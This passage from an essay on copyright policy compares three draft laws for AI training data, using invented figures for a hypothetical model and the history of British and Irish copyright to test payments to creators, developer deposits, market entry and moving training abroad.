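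Open Future criticises the Indian scheme for paying only copyright holders. But a levy does not have to follow copyright, and even a small share would raise annotators' pay substantially because there are so few ratings. One per cent of the $25 million would add about 12 cents to each of Larch's two million ratings, more than double the five cents per rating that the annotator in the earlier example earned. The same sum divided among the web pages would come to a fortieth of a cent per page.

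### Who has the money after the first contract

Unlike the Statute of Anne, Draft A stops creators from selling the right in advance, but a publisher could still take most of the money by contract. Suppose a contract leaves the training right with a novelist, makes her license it whenever the publisher asks, and gives the publisher 90 per cent of the fee. At $500 a title she would keep $50, slightly less than she could get from Draft C's levy. To prevent this, Draft A would have to cap the publisher's share of the fee and let authors refuse a licence whatever their contracts say.

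Draft C does better on this point, because the collecting society pays the creator and no contract can redirect the payment. A law worded to pay "rights holders" instead of creators would send the money for many academic books to their publishers. Publishers might offer smaller advances under either draft, but $52 gives them little reason to cut an advance by much.

Draft B fails this check completely, since it provides no money for creators to keep.

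### Whether developers would make deposits

Draft A requires no deposit. Draft B requires one only from developers that want the new right, and Larch's developer can already keep its weights secret without that right.

If the developer accepts the bargain, it gives up what Larch would earn after the third year, about $40 million in today's money. In return, it can sue anyone who copies the weights. Suppose a leak on the day of release would cost the developer half of Larch's earnings over three years, or about $380 million, also in today's money. Even with courts that could stop every copy, the right would be worth the deposit only if the chance of such a leak was more than about one in ten. Since trade secret law already covers some leaks and the sealed copy would bring its own risk, most developers of closed models would probably decline.

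Developers that already planned to publish their weights would accept Draft B's terms, because the right would let them charge companies that host the model. If deposit were a condition of selling Larch in the country, the other developers would deposit theirs too, but Draft B would then impose a duty rather than offer a bargain.

Draft C requires developers to provide an index of the training text instead of the weights. Developers have ignored similar duties when there was no penalty for delay, so Draft C needs serious fines. But it gives them less reason to hide what they used than Draft A does. Each book that a developer admits to using could cost it another $500 or $5,000 under Draft A, while the levy under Draft C is 2 per cent of revenue whether the index contains one novel or all 480,000 books. Only a developer that had used pirated copies would still have a strong motive to leave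 them out of the index.

### Control that lasts longer than the asset's value

Draft B's term fits Larch fairly well because the developer has earned nearly all of the model's lifetime value by the time the term ends. The weights would still be useful to researchers, and possibly to some businesses.

Under Drafts A and C, nobody else ever gets Larch, because neither draft requires the developer to hand over the weights. After 28 years, Larch's margin would be less than a cent a year, but the developer could still keep the weights secret or delete them.

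Draft A also fits the training data poorly, but in the opposite direction. A web page with yesterday's football results would stay under its owner's control for at least 14 years, as long as a textbook would. Draft C handles this better because the payment falls with the model's revenue, but it still treats the football results and the textbook alike unless the collecting society pays more for works that last.

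### Whether a newcomer can enter

Draft A doesn't forbid exclusive licences, so it could let established companies keep outsiders from competing, as the leading London booksellers did after 1710. For $20 million, an established developer could buy sole use of the 20,000 most useful books for three years, at $1,000 a title, twice the lower price. A ban on exclusive licences would prevent this, but a newcomer would still have to pay the same price per book as Google.

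Draft B adds no fee for training and lets newcomers train similar models independently. Newcomers would gain little from Larch's release while free models are only about three months behind the best closed ones.

Draft C is easiest on newcomers with no sales, because they would owe no levy. Keeping an index would cost money, and a small company might find that harder to bear than the levy. Still, a newcomer could start with the same books as Larch without first negotiating with 480,000 authors.

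### Doing the work abroad

Parliament left Ireland out of the act of 1710. Deazley notes that the historian Harry Ransom counted this omission among the act's faults. Dublin printers could lawfully reprint London books, and their copies often reached the English market (McNally, in *Copyright and wrong*). Parliament had banned unauthorised imports, but the ban stopped only the copies that somebody caught.

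Parliament closed the gap in 1801, after the union of Britain and Ireland. *Commentary on Copyright Act 1801* (Deazley, 2008) describes the effects on Ireland. The Irish reprint trade ended, and an official inquiry in 1821 reported that the law had nearly destroyed publishing in Ireland. The Irish still bought books, but most now came from Britain. Imports had averaged £655 a year in 1782–86 and were about nine times as high by 1807–11. Henry Carey, an American publisher who reprinted British books, later used Ireland as a warning against a copyright treaty with Britain. A country that earns money from hosting AI training could use the same argument today.

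Moving a training run abroad is much easier than smuggling books. A country's copyright law normally covers only what happens inside that country, and the UK government lists Japan and Singapore among the countries with exceptions that can cover AI training. Singapore's exception lets developers use infringing copies if they did not know the copies infringed. Britain has decided not to change its law on foreign-trained models for now, and is leaving the question to the courts in *Getty v. Stability AI* (Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*).

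In July 2026 a judge in Delhi ruled on the news agency ANI's claim against OpenAI. The judge found that Indian law applied because OpenAI had accessed ANI's content from India, but that an exception for research protected the training. Business Standard's *OpenAI challenges Indian copyright law's reach over AI training done abroad* (2026) reports that OpenAI is challenging the finding on Indian law, arguing that merely accessing content does not infringe copyright and that the training took place entirely outside India. ANI replies that the training begins with taking articles from its website. The appeal was due to be heard on 5 December. Even if ANI wins, a developer might avoid the rule by getting the same articles from a copy on a foreign server.

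The place where people use a model is harder to move than the place where it is trained. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, concludes that the EU can regulate a chatbot's use of news articles in its answers without regulating beyond its territory. The Court of Justice of the European Union has yet to rule, and his advice does not bind it. A legislature could similarly attach its conditions to the sale of a model, wherever the developer trained it.

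The danger is that developers will stop selling there. A paper for Onward, a British centre-right think tank, opposes compulsory licensing and points out that Britain accounts for less than 4 per cent of the world economy. It argues that blocking models that break British rules could amount to an import ban on the leading ones, and that such a rule would conflict with the Berne Convention. The Berne objection is stronger against a law that calls foreign training an infringement than against a charge on domestic sales.

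How likely developers are to leave depends heavily on the draft. Suppose Britain supplies 4 per cent of Larch's sales, giving the developer a margin of about $33 million there over three years. If Britain made Draft A's licences a condition of sale, the licences for books alone would cost $240 million even at the lower price, so the developer would leave. Draft C would cost it 2 per cent of about $50 million in British revenue, or $1 million, so it would almost certainly stay.

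Draft A could work if several countries adopted it together, because one set of licences would serve them all. At $500 a title, those countries would need to provide at least 29 per cent of Larch's margin for staying to be worth the cost of the licences. At $5,000 a title, the licences would cost more than Larch earns worldwide.

Draft B has a different problem with borders. The developer can train Larch anywhere and still claim the right, but a company in a country without the law could host a leaked copy and sell its answers over the internet. Draft B could give other countries a reason to pass the same law by copying the American chip law's condition for protecting foreign companies.

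The table leaves out the power to refuse. Only Draft A gives creators that power, and some would value it more than any of the payments. The results also depend on the invented figures, especially how fast Larch loses value.

| Check | Draft A: creators' training right | Draft B: right in weights | Draft C: disclosure and payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the money stay with creators? | Only if publishers' contracts cannot take the fees | There is none | Yes, but at most about $52 a book |
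| Do developers make deposits? | None required | Mostly those that would publish anyway | An index of the text, if fines are high enough |
| Does control outlast value? | Yes, for most web pages and for secret weights | Not by much, for deposited weights | Yes for secret weights, no for payments |
| Can a newcomer enter? | With fewer books, if exclusive licences are banned | Yes, with no new fees | Yes, with fees only on revenue |
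| Can developers avoid it abroad? | Yes, unless large markets act together | Yes, and copiers can too | They can move the training but not the local sales |
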